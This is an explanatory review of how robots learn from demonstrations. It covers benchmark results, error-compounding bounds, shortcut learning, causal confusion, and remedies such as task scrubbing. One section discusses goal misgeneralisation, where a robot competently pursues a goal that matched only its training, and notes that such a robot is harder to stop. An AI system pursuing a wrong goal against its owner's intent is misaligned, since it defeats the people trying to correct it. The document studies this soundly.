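Patel and colleagues studied how BPP used the recording by measuring its attention, the weight the network gave to each part of the demonstration at each moment. During a drawing, the attention moved steadily along the recording. When the researchers erased part of a drawing halfway through, the attention went back to the matching part of the recording and then advanced again. On tabletop tasks, such as opening a drawer and then putting something on the cabinet, it jumped to the next event, such as the next object to grasp or place to put one. The same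 design apparently followed a path when drawing and a series of events in tabletop tasks, depending on what its training tasks had required. Attention is only partial evidence, since it shows where a network gets information but not how the network uses it.

BPP did much worse at folding a sweater. The researchers trained it on only three tasks: folding in the left sleeve, folding in the right sleeve, and folding up the bottom. The sweater always started flat, so BPP could not tell from the scene which fold was wanted. A similar policy given a verbal instruction succeeded in 74 of 75 attempts, while BPP, given a demonstration, succeeded in 59.

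Four of BPP's 16 failures were dropped sleeves. In the other 12, the robot carried out all or part of a different fold. When shown how to fold the bottom up, it folded in the right sleeve six times. Four times, the right gripper correctly took hold of the bottom edge while the left gripper folded in the left sleeve. In these 12 failures, the robot handled the cloth competently but misidentified the task. It fell back on another routine from its training instead of copying the demonstrated movement or pursuing the demonstrated goal.

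Patel and colleagues suggest that a recording confuses the policy because it contains many details that don't help to tell three folds apart, such as its length and how the sweater happens to lie. More varied training seems to help. In the drawing experiments, the error on new drawings kept falling until BPP had trained on roughly 1,000 different ones. The laundry result comes from a single training run, so the exact numbers could easily change, but it agrees with Skild AI's finding that verbal instructions worked better than video when training data was limited.

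### Changing the scene

In BPP's tests, the objects were the same in the demonstration and the rollout, so the robot never had to manage without something the demonstrator had used. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for that problem, pairing a video of a person doing a task with a robot scene that differs from the video at one of four levels. The robot is not told the level and has to work out how much of the demonstration it can still follow.

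Zhou and colleagues tested four policies designed by other groups on five tasks absent from the policies' pretraining. They first fine-tuned each policy on ten demonstrations per task. People then watched the demonstration alongside the robot's attempt and judged whether the attempt succeeded. The strongest policy was XSkill, which learns a shared representation of skills from videos of people and robots. The table illustrates the levels with Zhou and colleagues' example of making tea, but the success rates are for the five test tasks.

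| Level | What differs from the demonstration | Example: the person steeps a tea bag | Average of four policies | XSkill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing relevant | The tea bag is in the same place | 42% | 53% |
| L1 | The positions of the objects | The tea bag is in front instead of on the right | 42% | 57% |
| L2 | The objects, though they are of the same kind | There are loose tea leaves | 39% | 56% |
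| L3 | The objects and how they have to be used | There is only matcha powder, which has to be mixed in | 29% | 29% |

The average hardly changes until L3. Zhou and colleagues infer that current policies can handle a new layout or a similar object, but not an object that must be used differently to achieve the same goal. That conclusion depends heavily on XSkill, which accounts for about two thirds of the drop between L2 and L3. The other three policies were weak at every level, averaging 33% at L2 and 29% at L3, so they provide little evidence about which level is hardest.

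Even 29% may overstate how well the policies infer a purpose. Each task has only one substitution at each level, and every level received the same amount of training, so a policy could have trained with the same substitute it later had to use. When the policies received only the human video, with no fine-tuning on the new tasks, the best success rate averaged over all levels was 29% on real robots and 13% in simulation. On the other hand, Zhou and colleagues froze the parts of the networks that process images and language to make the comparison fair, and they acknowledge that this reduces accuracy somewhat.

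*RoboDemo* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher success rate for a newer policy on the same benchmark, 90.7%, but the test was easier because the tasks were in the policy's training set. In one comparison, the policy reached 89.5% with a human video and 90.0% with a robot recording that software had selected to match the instruction and the scene. For a familiar task, the demonstration may only need to identify the routine, so these scores reveal little about whether the policy could infer an unfamiliar goal. Ma and colleagues also note that a demonstration shows how a task should progress, not how far the robot has got. Their policy therefore stores the demonstration separately from its memory of the current attempt, so that events during the attempt don't overwrite the intended procedure.

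Skild AI ran a similar test on S1, using a task the model had already learned and making the scene progressively less like the demonstration. According to the company, S1 could still do the task when the objects were moved by up to 30 cm and turned by up to 45°, and when they were replaced with others that had the same use. Its success fell significantly only when the new positions required the opposite arm to do half of the actions.

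This fits poorly with the company's statement that S1 treats a demonstration as "a specification of the goal, not a trajectory to reproduce". The goal of shelving a mug is the same whichever arm does it. In the same announcement, Skild AI also says that an instruction allows many valid ways of doing a task, while a demonstration specifies one. The test results match this explanation better. S1 seems to take both a goal and a rough plan from the video, including which arm does what, and to adapt the details.

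### Behaviour nobody demonstrated

The companies' most striking evidence that their robots pursue goals comes from videos of robots doing things nobody had shown them.

| Model | What people demonstrated | What the robot did | Fine-tuned on the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1.5 | Sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush | Swept with a banana, or scooped up the block with a dustpan and tipped it in | Yes, on five minutes of data |
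| GEN-1.5 | Putting a block into an open bowl | Removed a sheet of paper that covered the bowl, and sometimes put it back afterwards | Yes, with one update on five minutes of data |
| GEN-1.5 | Putting one block into one bowl | Sometimes sorted blocks by colour or category | Yes |
| GEN-1.5 | Turning a jar lid with one hand | Sometimes used both hands | Yes |
| S1 | Watering a plant from a watering can | Used a cup of water when there was no can | No |
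| S1 | Filling a glass with juice | Topped up a glass that was already nearly full | No |
| S1 | Dropping an egg too early and making a mess | Did the same step with a controlled movement | No |

Both companies selected these examples, and neither says how many attempts it made or how often the robot did something less sensible. The clips show that such behaviour is possible, but an owner can't use them to estimate how likely it is.

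All the GEN-1.5 cases in the table come from fine-tuned models, so they don't show what the model does after a single demonstration in its prompt. Generalist AI says that prompted models can improvise too, but that skills learned this way are more brittle than fine-tuned ones. It also reports, without giving measurements, that improvisation is stronger after fewer fine-tuning steps. The company tentatively suggests that a lightly fine-tuned model stays closer to its pretraining and can draw on more behaviours when something unexpected happens. If the trend holds, an owner who wants the robot to keep to the demonstrated method may need to fine-tune it for longer, and the robot would probably lose some of its ability to deal with surprises.

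The dustpan is the hardest case to explain as copying, because lifting and tipping a block involves different contacts from sweeping it. The egg is more ambiguous. S1 may have recognised the drop as a mistake, as Skild AI's description suggests, but a model trained mostly on careful handling would also tend to handle an egg carefully, even if it had not understood the demonstrator's intention. A useful test would be to demonstrate something equally unusual on purpose, such as dropping a ball into a bucket from a height. If the robot lowers the ball gently instead, it is replacing unusual movements with common ones, and with the egg the common movement happened to be what the demonstrator intended. The same tendency may explain why the other robot tried to close a window after a demonstration of opening it.

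Sorting the blocks, by contrast, doesn't serve the demonstrated goal, so the aim must have come from pretraining. Generalist AI calls this a "tendency to organize". Some owners would welcome it, but someone who had laid out the blocks in a particular pattern would not.

### When should a robot depart from the demonstration?

One reason for a robot to pursue the goal is that scenes change. A robot that will use only the demonstrated tool, for example, can't work when that tool is missing. People also make mistakes while demonstrating, and few owners want the robot to repeat them. Zhou and colleagues argue that future systems should treat a demonstration as evidence about a purpose instead of transcribing it once and executing it.

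The argument against pursuing only the goal is that the owner may also care about the method. Huang and colleagues give the example of a robot that puts an object in the right place but does not grasp it by the handle, even though the task required it. If the object is a clean glass, the owner may mind the fingerprints. The order of steps can matter just as much, and so can the route, for instance if the owner deliberately carried a mug around a laptop.

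Developers sometimes decide in advance which features of a demonstration count. Any2Act's translation of human videos keeps the contacts, the order of the steps and the final state but not the path, so it could easily omit a detour around the laptop. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that neither the images nor the joint angles record how hard the hands press. An owner who handles something gently to show that it is fragile may therefore fail to convey this to the robot.

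A benchmark's choice of tasks can also favour substitution. Zhou and colleagues left out L3 for a few tasks where a substitute would be unsafe or hard to define, such as handling hazardous liquids in a laboratory. This is sensible, but it makes substitution the right answer in every remaining L3 task. A policy that substitutes whenever it can loses no points, so even a perfect L3 score wouldn't show that the policy would leave a task undone when it should.

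S1's plant shows how the same inference can help in one kitchen and do harm in another. Suppose two owners record themselves watering a plant from a can. The next day the can is missing, and a cup of tap water is on the counter. In both kitchens, the robot infers that the goal is to water the plant and that any container of water will do. The first owner has an ordinary houseplant and used the can because it was handy. The second has a Venus flytrap, which the minerals in tap water can kill, and keeps rainwater in the can.

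| Robot's approach | Ordinary houseplant | Venus flytrap |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for the can | The plant goes without water for a day | The plant goes without water for a day, but avoids the tap water |
| Uses the cup | The plant gets its water | The plant gets water that may slowly kill it |

If nine out of ten owners have ordinary plants, using the cup is the right choice 90% of the time, and a developer who compares success rates will prefer it. But suppose that harming a flytrap is 20 times as bad as leaving a houseplant dry for a day, and that the flytrap can easily wait. Over ten kitchens, waiting for the can then does 9 units of harm, one for each houseplant, while using the cup does 20, so the approach that succeeds more often also does more harm. This holds whenever harming a flytrap is more than 9 times as bad as leaving a houseplant dry, but neither recording shows how bad a mistake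 would be.

Broad pretraining might solve this particular problem, because a model that has learned about plants from the web could recognise a flytrap and leave the cup alone. This is a good argument for goal-seeking robots with wide knowledge, but it works only when the owner's reason is common knowledge. If the owner had mixed a treatment for a sick houseplant into the can that morning, recognising the plant wouldn't help. A reviewer might not notice the mistake either, since a video of the robot watering the plant from a cup would look like a success in both cases.

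## What goes wrong when the demonstrations do not represent the situation?

A demonstration can be ambiguous even if the robot later works in exactly the same scene. Four other failures arise when the new situation differs from the recordings, either the thousands in the pretraining data or the one the owner made this morning. These failures can look alike, because each time the mug ends up in the wrong place. To tell them apart, someone usually has to change one thing and watch what the robot does.

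| Failure | With the mug | A test that helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding error | The gripper drifts slightly, and each later movement is further off | Put the arm back on the demonstrated path and see whether it carries on normally |
| Causal confusion | Before closing the gripper, the robot waits for pressure in its fingers, which only comes after closing | Hide the pressure signal, or set it by hand |
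| Shortcut | The robot shelves whatever it finds in morning light, because the owner recorded all the shelving in the morning | Give the same instruction in different light |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The robot carefully carries the mug to the top of a new fridge, because the shelf used to be the highest surface | Move the suspected goal and see whether the robot follows it |

The categories overlap. Causal confusion is a kind of shortcut, and a shortcut can lead a robot to pursue the wrong goal.

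### Compounding error

A policy that drifts off the demonstrated path is more likely to make further mistakes, because the recordings don't cover the situations it then meets. Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much this can worsen the policy's performance.

Suppose a task takes T steps, a wrong step costs at most 1, and the policy has a probability ε of departing from the demonstrator at each step while it is still in familiar situations. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the argument. To make its first mistake at step t, the policy must get t − 1 steps right and the next one wrong, which has probability ε(1 − ε)^{t−1}. In the worst case it never finds its way back, and loses that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. The expected loss is therefore at most

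Σ ε(1 − ε)^{t−1} (T − t + 1) ≤ ε (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

where the sum runs over t from 1 to T. For long tasks this grows in proportion to εT².

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the sum on the left comes to 4.9 lost steps on average. If the robot lost only one step per mistake, the average would be 0.1. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the average loss to 18.8 steps, almost four times as much.

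Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the loss does grow this fast on some problems. They also prove a milder bound of uTε for tasks in which the demonstrator could recover from any single wrong action with an extra loss of at most u. If the gripper nudges the mug two centimetres to the side, recovery takes a few steps. If it drops the mug on a stone floor, u is as large as the loss from failing the rest of the task. In the milder bound, however, ε is the error rate in the situations the policy gets into. Behaviour cloning trains the policy only on the recorded situations, so a low error rate on the recordings doesn't guarantee a low one in the kitchen.

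Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth in general, even if it can ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches. Their proof treats all situations as unrelated, so the learner has no information about those it has never visited. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, get a much better result by assuming that the policy uses the same weights at every step, as in a neural network.

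Their version of behaviour cloning uses the logarithmic loss, −log π_θ(a_t | o_t), which becomes very large when the policy gives the demonstrator's action a tiny probability. Added up over a recording, these losses measure how likely the policy is to take all of the demonstrator's actions in a row. A policy that scores well therefore has a small chance of departing from the demonstrator anywhere in the attempt, and there is no need to multiply by T again. With n demonstrations and a choice among |Π| candidate policies, the expected loss is of order

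R log|Π| / n

where R is the largest total reward. If every step counts for 1, then R = T and the loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If all that counts is whether the mug reaches the shelf, then R = 1 and the length drops out altogether.

The result holds only if one of the candidate policies matches the demonstrator exactly and the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. If the demonstrator's choices vary at random, quadratic growth can return. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. Once they had adjusted the rewards for length, lengthening either task did not make the imitation worse.

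Most robots move continuously, so a policy never matches the demonstrator's joint angles exactly and, in the sense of these proofs, departs from the demonstrator at every step. The result then depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow. If each step enlarges the deviation by 5%, an error of 0.1 mm becomes 13 mm after 100 steps and 1.7 m after 200.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that such exponential growth can occur even on a stable machine, where disturbances die out by themselves. The proof uses two possible machines, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator's corrections work well on its own machine but would destabilise the other, and the learner cannot tell from the recordings which machine it has. Doing nothing would be safe on both machines but would not imitate either demonstrator.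 A policy that imitates the demonstrator closely will therefore destabilise at least one of the machines.

This holds for any method that learns from demonstrations alone, including inverse reinforcement learning, as long as the resulting policy is smooth and deterministic. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a machine designed to be difficult in this way. Ordinary behaviour cloning drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which generates movements by correcting random numbers, did better, and better still when it carried out four or eight actions at a time without new observations in between. But in the long run, sending the machine no commands produced smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

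Many current vision-language-action models already generate movements in blocks. The usual reason for these designs is that people do the same task in different ways, but the result suggests that they help even with a single, perfectly consistent demonstrator. They offer no guarantee on an unstable machine, such as a robot balancing on two legs. In the worst case, no method that uses only demonstrations can keep errors on such a machine from growing exponentially.

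Better demonstrations can prevent errors from compounding exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning limits compounding if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations and the demonstrator keeps the machine steady. An operator who records fifty flawless, nearly identical movements may therefore protect the policy less than one who wobbles and recovers. The exponential result is also a worst case. Foster and colleagues simulated a walking robot that also moves continuously, and its policy showed no such growth in error.

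### Causal confusion

De Haan and colleagues described the standard example of causal confusion in 2019. A network learns to drive from recordings that show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking so well that the network can learn to brake when the light is on and make little use of the view of the road. When the network drives the car itself, the light stays off because nobody has braked, and the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian. If the developers cover the light, the network predicts the recorded driver's actions less accurately but drives better.

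A robot arm can fail in the same way if its policy receives its own previous commands. Suppose a ten-second demonstration contains 200 gripper commands, and the gripper closes once and opens once. A policy that repeats the previous command matches about 99% of the demonstrated commands, but it never picks up the mug. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help, since repeating the previous command would predict those just as well. Someone has to remove the previous commands from the policy's input, change them by hand, or let the policy act and see what happens.

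### Shortcuts

A cue that merely coincides with the demonstrator's action can mislead the robot, even if the action didn't cause it. If the owner records herself shelving mugs in the morning and putting plates in the sink in the evening, the robot can learn to choose the task by the light instead of by what she asks for.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, calculate how little a policy may lose by ignoring the instruction. Let a be the robot's action, o the camera images and ℓ the instruction. The lowest training loss that a policy can reach is the entropy of the action, H, which is the average uncertainty that remains given what the policy uses. For a policy that uses both the images and the instruction, that is H(a | o, ℓ). For one that uses only the images, it is H(a | o). The difference is the information that the instruction adds about the action, and this has an upper limit:

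H(a | o) − H(a | o, ℓ) = H(ℓ | o) − H(ℓ | o, a) ≤ H(ℓ | o)

The last step holds because entropy can't be negative. Ignoring the instruction therefore increases the loss by at most H(ℓ | o), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known.

Suppose the owner gives one of two instructions in morning light, and 98% of the time it is the one about mugs. The remaining uncertainty is

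−0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.14 bits

If the two instructions were equally common, the figure would be 1 bit. A policy that ignores her instructions will do the wrong task every time she gives the rarer one in the morning, but these errors will barely raise the average training loss.

The bound shows that a policy would lose little by taking the shortcut, but not that it will take it. Xu and colleagues argue that training tends towards the policy that uses only the images because that policy is simpler. This is plausible, but the data can't be the whole explanation, because policies trained on identical recordings differ a great deal in how readily they follow irrelevant cues.

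**Fragmented datasets.** Large robot datasets make this problem worse, according to *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The paper examines Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million recordings that many laboratories made separately. Each laboratory's part has little variety, and the parts barely overlap. Three policies trained on the collection were told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part. All three kept trying to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in another part.

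Xing and colleagues measure the problem with the normalised mutual information between the task and an irrelevant cue, such as the camera's viewpoint. The measure is 1 if each completely determines the other and 0 if they are independent. For two equally large sets of recordings that have no tasks and no viewpoints in common, it equals

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of tasks and of viewpoints inside each set, in bits. With one task and one viewpoint per set, C is 0 and the measure is 1. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints per set, each of the four kinds of variety is worth 2 bits, so C is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3. The viewpoint still reveals which set a recording comes from, but that leaves more of the task undecided. If the sets overlap, the measure can fall further, and it reaches zero when the overlap is complete.

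They tested this on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In training, one range of viewpoints always appeared with one set of object positions, and another range with another set. In the test, they swapped the pairings. When each set had little variety, the policies relied completely on the viewpoint and never succeeded. More variety within the sets, or a smaller difference between them, reduced this reliance in nearly every comparison. The policies stopped following the viewpoint before they began to succeed, so a developer who looked only at success rates would have missed the first improvement.

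Varying the demonstrations can also make a robot perform worse. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, the success rate of one policy, MiniVLA, fell to zero. An owner who varies the light between tasks, but not within each task, would be making the same mistake.

### A memory that works as a clock

Elapsed time can also be a shortcut. In *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, Zhang and An (2026) studied policies that keep a record of the current attempt. In one task, the robot must place a cube on a target up to five times, then press a button. The scene looks much the same before each repetition, so the robot has to remember how many it has done. Its memory holds 32 images, spread evenly over the attempt and marked with the time.

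Without interruptions, the policy succeeded in 47 of 50 attempts. When the researchers made it pause twice for five seconds, it succeeded in 16. On a similar task, successes fell from 44 to 10. In almost every failure, the robot pressed the button too early. With the pauses, no attempt that required two or more repetitions succeeded, although nothing in the scene had changed while the robot waited.

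To find out whether the pause was the problem, Zhang and An repeated it but kept its images out of the memory and stopped the clock. The number of successful attempts returned to within three of its original level. They then removed the pauses and changed only the time marks. When the clock ran 1.5 times too fast, successes fell from 47 to 18, and in every failure the robot pressed too early. When the clock ran at half speed, the robot did extra repetitions.

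A policy would learn to count seconds instead of repetitions because the people and programs that give demonstrations repeat a movement at a fairly steady pace. In the training recordings, elapsed time alone gave the right number of completed repetitions 89% of the time on the first task and 80% on the second. Pauses would have made elapsed time less reliable, but the recordings contained almost none.

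A policy trained without the time marks still had only 21 and 14 successes out of 50 with pauses, because images of the robot waiting still took up places in the memory. Adding pauses to the training data didn't remove the failure either, and it made the policy worse at counting. Changing how the memory stores events recovered at least half of the lost success without retraining. The changed memory merges any stretch after which the scene returns to an earlier state.

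A robot that stops whenever a child comes near might therefore skip part of its job afterwards. Pauses can also push the demonstration out of the robot's memory. In another task, the robot first watches a video, which shares the 32 places in memory with the current attempt. Two 15-second pauses cut success from 33 to 7 out of 50. GEN-1.5 also keeps its prompt and its recent observations in one memory, so the same test would be worth running on it.

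### When a high score hides a shortcut

The standard LIBERO test uses the same tasks, objects and instructions as the training recordings, so a policy can score well by recognising the scene and repeating the recorded movements. LIBERO-PRO, a 2025 variant, prevents this by either swapping the objects' positions and keeping the instruction, or keeping the scene and naming a different object in the instruction. For instance, if the mug and the bowl change places, a policy that reaches for the mug's old position gets the bowl.

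Xu and colleagues ran several policies, including their own, APT, on both versions. The averages for the two changes cover LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

| Policy | Original LIBERO | Objects swapped | Different object named |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 21% | 1% |
| APT | 96% | 20% | 18% |

Someone who saw only the first column would think the three policies equally good. OpenVLA, another widely used policy, also scored 0% on both changes.

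The meaning of a benchmark score depends heavily on how the benchmark changes the instruction. OpenVLA scored 81% on LIBERO-Plus, a related test that rewords the instructions but keeps the task the same. This does not establish that OpenVLA understands instructions, because a policy that ignores them and recognises the scene would also pass. OpenVLA's 0% on LIBERO-PRO suggests that it was doing something like this.

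The newer recombination test from Case Western Reserve University, in which π0.5 fell from 94% to 39%, supports this finding. Zhang and colleagues also tested X-VLA, which fell from 97.6% on the original tasks to 20.6% on the changed ones. X-VLA succeeded 39% of the time when only the destination changed and never when only the scene changed. Both groups were promoting their own remedies and had a reason to show existing policies at their weakest, but they found similarly large drops using different changes. All of these scores come from simulation.

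### Does the robot pursue the wrong goal, or just fail?

In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The term's usual meaning comes from two 2022 papers, one by Langosco and colleagues and one by Shah and colleagues. In the best-known example, a program learned to play a video game in which a coin was always at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the program still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, often passing the coin on the way. If it had fallen into the first pit, the failure would have been one of ability.

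A low success rate can't separate the two. In *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues therefore also counted how often a robot attempted the task that an irrelevant cue suggested. In one simulated test, the robot had to put a cube on the left or right mat. During training, the background was brown whenever the left mat was correct and white whenever the right one was. The researchers then tested each instruction with both backgrounds.

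| Policy | Success, familiar pairs | Success, crossed pairs | Attempted the background's task, crossed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | 98% | 5% | 0% |

Both policies almost always failed on crossed pairs. π0 took the action associated with the background, whereas SmolVLA never chose the arm that went with the background, so its failures look more like an inability to do the task in an unfamiliar scene.

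The same thing happened on a real robot. Gerigk and colleagues trained a variant of SmolVLA to place a purple cup on the left, with a blue towel in the background, and a green cup on the right, without the towel. It succeeded every time when the instruction and scene were paired as in training. In the 40 trials that paired each instruction with the other scene, it always placed the cup on the side that matched the cup and background in training, not the side given in the instruction.

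This comes close to establishing goal misgeneralisation, but the researchers recorded which gripper closed to grasp the cup, not whether the robot completed the wrong task. It probably could have completed it, given how well it did on familiar pairs. A harder question is whether the robot was pursuing a goal at all or repeating a movement that the towel had triggered. Moving the left target during the attempt would help to settle this, because a robot pursuing a goal would follow the target rather than put the cup down in the old place.

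Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation for the failures they studied, in which policies seemed to repeat a training movement linked to the most prominent things in view. The sweater-folding robot that made the wrong fold is an even weaker case, because it was tested on the same folds it had trained on, so nothing had changed that would explain the error.

An owner can stop a robot that is repeating a routine by moving the mug out of the way, but a robot that pursues a goal may go and fetch the mug. Any2Act did this with a bag that someone had pulled out of its gripper. This ability to recover is valuable when the goal is right, but it makes the robot harder to stop when the goal is wrong.

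### Far from the training data, or far from the demonstration

A robot that learns from a prompt can face two kinds of distribution shift, because the scene can differ from its pretraining data and from the demonstration. An owner's kitchen may look unlike anything in the pretraining data, even if she recorded the demonstration there a minute earlier. If she rearranges the kitchen next month, it will also differ from the demonstration. Skild AI tested its model S1 for each kind of shift separately, using the same five levels.

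| Level | What changes |
|---|---|
| L1 | Nothing |
| L2 | All objects move by 15 cm and turn by 30° |
| L3 | All objects move by 30 cm and turn by 45° |
| L4 | Other objects with the same use replace them, at heights that differ by about 15 cm |
| L5 | Half of the robot's actions now require the opposite arm |

To test the effect of distance from the training data, the company chose a task that S1 had practised under a narrow range of conditions. It compared S1 with a version that received a verbal instruction instead of a video. At L5, the language version lost up to three times as much of its success as S1 did. The language version handled small shifts in position but failed when the task required new movements. The video presumably helped because it could show a plan that suited the new layout, including which arm to use.

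The test mentioned earlier measured distance from the demonstration, and success fell significantly only at L5. At that level the video no longer helped, because it showed a plan the robot could not follow.

An owner can reduce the second distance by taking a few minutes to record a new demonstration after she moves the furniture, but she can't do much about the first. The company ran these tests itself and changed one distance at a time, so the results don't show what happens when the video is old and the kitchen is also unlike the training data.

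### Remedies for shortcuts

The simplest remedy is to record demonstrations in which the coincidence does not hold. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on a real arm with two objects, each filmed from a different viewpoint. When the viewpoints were swapped, the model succeeded 20% of the time, and human judges gave it a shortcut score of 0.6, where 0 means no shortcut. After they added recordings of a third object from both viewpoints, success rose to 75% and the shortcut score fell to 0.

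The new recordings only made the viewpoint a less reliable guide to the task, since they did not show either of the original objects from its missing viewpoint. If the third object makes up half the recordings from each viewpoint, the normalised mutual information falls from 1 to 0.4. For the owner with the morning and evening recordings, a few demonstrations of a third task at both times of day might help as much as repeating everything.

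When making new recordings is impractical, software can alter the old ones. Xing and colleagues generated images of each object as it would look from the other viewpoint. This raised success from 20% to 55%, a smaller gain than the real recordings produced. They warn that adding data split into the same separate pieces can make generalisation worse.

Xu and colleagues instead train the part of the network that produces movements on images alone first, and add instructions only afterwards. By then the policy has already learned to predict what it can from the scene, so using the instruction is the obvious way to reduce its error further. In tests on a real arm with unfamiliar objects, containers and surroundings, their method, APT, succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts and π0.5 in 16.

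Gerigk and colleagues try to make the visual cue harder to use, a method they call task scrubbing. During training, a small extra network tries to guess the task from the processed images. The training program adjusts the image-processing part of the policy in the opposite direction, to make the guess fail. The instruction then becomes the more dependable guide to the task. On the same kind of crossed viewpoints that Xing and colleagues used, averaged over three training runs, the results were:

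| Policy | Success, crossed pairs | Followed the viewpoint | Success, familiar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

On the real robot with the cups and the towel, success on crossed pairs rose from 0% to 100%, but this result comes from a single training run. π0.5 was harder to correct. It still used the shortcut about 90% of the time in one of its three runs, and its average success on familiar pairs fell by 21 points.

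The method has been tried on only two tasks at a time, and its user must choose how strongly to scrub. Gerigk and colleagues chose the strength partly by checking success on crossed pairs, which they could build because they had planted the cue themselves. A developer who doesn't know which cue a policy relies on can't build those pairs, and Gerigk and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the strength without such tests is still an open problem.

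Someone also has to decide which cues are irrelevant. Suppose the owner keeps mugs on a shelf in the kitchen and on a tray in her office, and in both rooms says only "put the mug away". Only the background distinguishes the two tasks. A robot that has learned to disregard the room will get one of them wrong, and scrubbing would remove this background along with the brown and white ones.

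## How can people teach so that less is left open?

A person teaching a robot usually knows which features of the task matter, even if no single demonstration makes this clear. She can pass on some of this knowledge by choosing demonstrations that rule out wrong interpretations of the task. She can also add an instruction, correct the robot's mistakes, let it practise, or answer its questions.

### Choosing demonstrations

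Suppose the owner of a wheeled robot wants it to keep off the carpet. If the way round the carpet is as short as the way across, a demonstration of going round shows only that carpet is no better than tiles. If going round means crossing three tiles instead of one square of carpet, the demonstration shows that a square of carpet is at least three times as bad as a tile. The longer detour rules out more possible rewards, even though the owner wants the same thing in both cases.

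Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use such differences to search for the smallest set of demonstrations that teaches a task. They describe each state s by a list of features φ(s), such as tile and carpet, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = w · φ(s). For these weights, Ng and Russell's condition for a reward to fit the teacher's behaviour becomes

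w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

Here a is the teacher's action in state s, b is any other action, and μ(s, a) is the expected discounted total of each feature if the robot takes a in s and then acts as the teacher would. Without discounting, the long detour gives 3w_tile − w_carpet ≥ 0, so if w_tile is −1, w_carpet can be at most −3.

The program starts from the teacher's complete policy and works out all the inequalities that follow from it. It then looks for the smallest set of demonstrations that implies the same inequalities. This is a set cover problem, and solving it exactly can take impractically long, so the program first picks the demonstration that supplies the most inequalities, then repeatedly adds the one that supplies the most new ones until all are covered. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) applies the same shortcut to a simple form of behaviour cloning.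 The shortcut needs at most roughly log(|A| − 1) times as many examples as the minimum, where |A| is the number of possible actions. With 21 actions, that is about three times as many.

An earlier method, by Cakmak and Lopes, estimated what share of all possible rewards still fitted the demonstrations and picked the next demonstration to reduce this share the most. Brown and Niekum point out that this method can stop too soon. If the teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in the same state, the only reward weights that still fit are those that give both actions exactly the same value. With three weights, these form a flat sheet, which has no volume, so the method's estimate of the remaining uncertainty falls to zero even though many different rewards still fit.

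To use Brown and Niekum's program, an owner would have to write down her reward in numbers and know how every action changes the scene, which few people could do. The guarantee also covers only the environment that the program analysed. But people can still use the idea behind the program, which is to demonstrate in a scene where the wrong readings of the demonstration would lead to a different action.

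### Showing a task and doing it

People choose informative demonstrations to some extent without any program. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model a teacher who picks demonstration j for reward R with a probability proportional to

P(R | j)^α

P(R | j) is the probability an observer would assign to R after watching j, if the observer thought the demonstrator was simply doing the task. The larger α is, the more strongly the teacher favours demonstrations that make R easier to infer.

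Suppose two equally short routes lead to a cupboard, and one of them starts towards the sink. Someone going to the cupboard takes each route half the time. Someone going to the sink starts the same way as the sink-side route 40% of the time, and the same way as the other route 10% of the time. If both destinations are equally likely beforehand, an observer gives the cupboard a probability of 56% after seeing the sink-side start and 83% after seeing the other. The other route is therefore clearer, and a teacher with α = 1 takes it 60% of the time, while one with α = 5 takes it 88% of the time.

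To test the model, Ho and colleagues had 59 people move across a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The others, who were teaching, earned it if a partner did well after watching their moves. Entering a goal was enough to identify it, but the teachers still took the more informative final approach in an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those just doing the task.

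In another experiment, people moved across tiles of three colours, and each colour either was harmless or took away points. People who were just playing took efficient routes, while those who were teaching walked over several harmless colours and went back and forth between them. The teachers returned to earlier tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the players. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the true reward better from the teachers' paths than from the players'.

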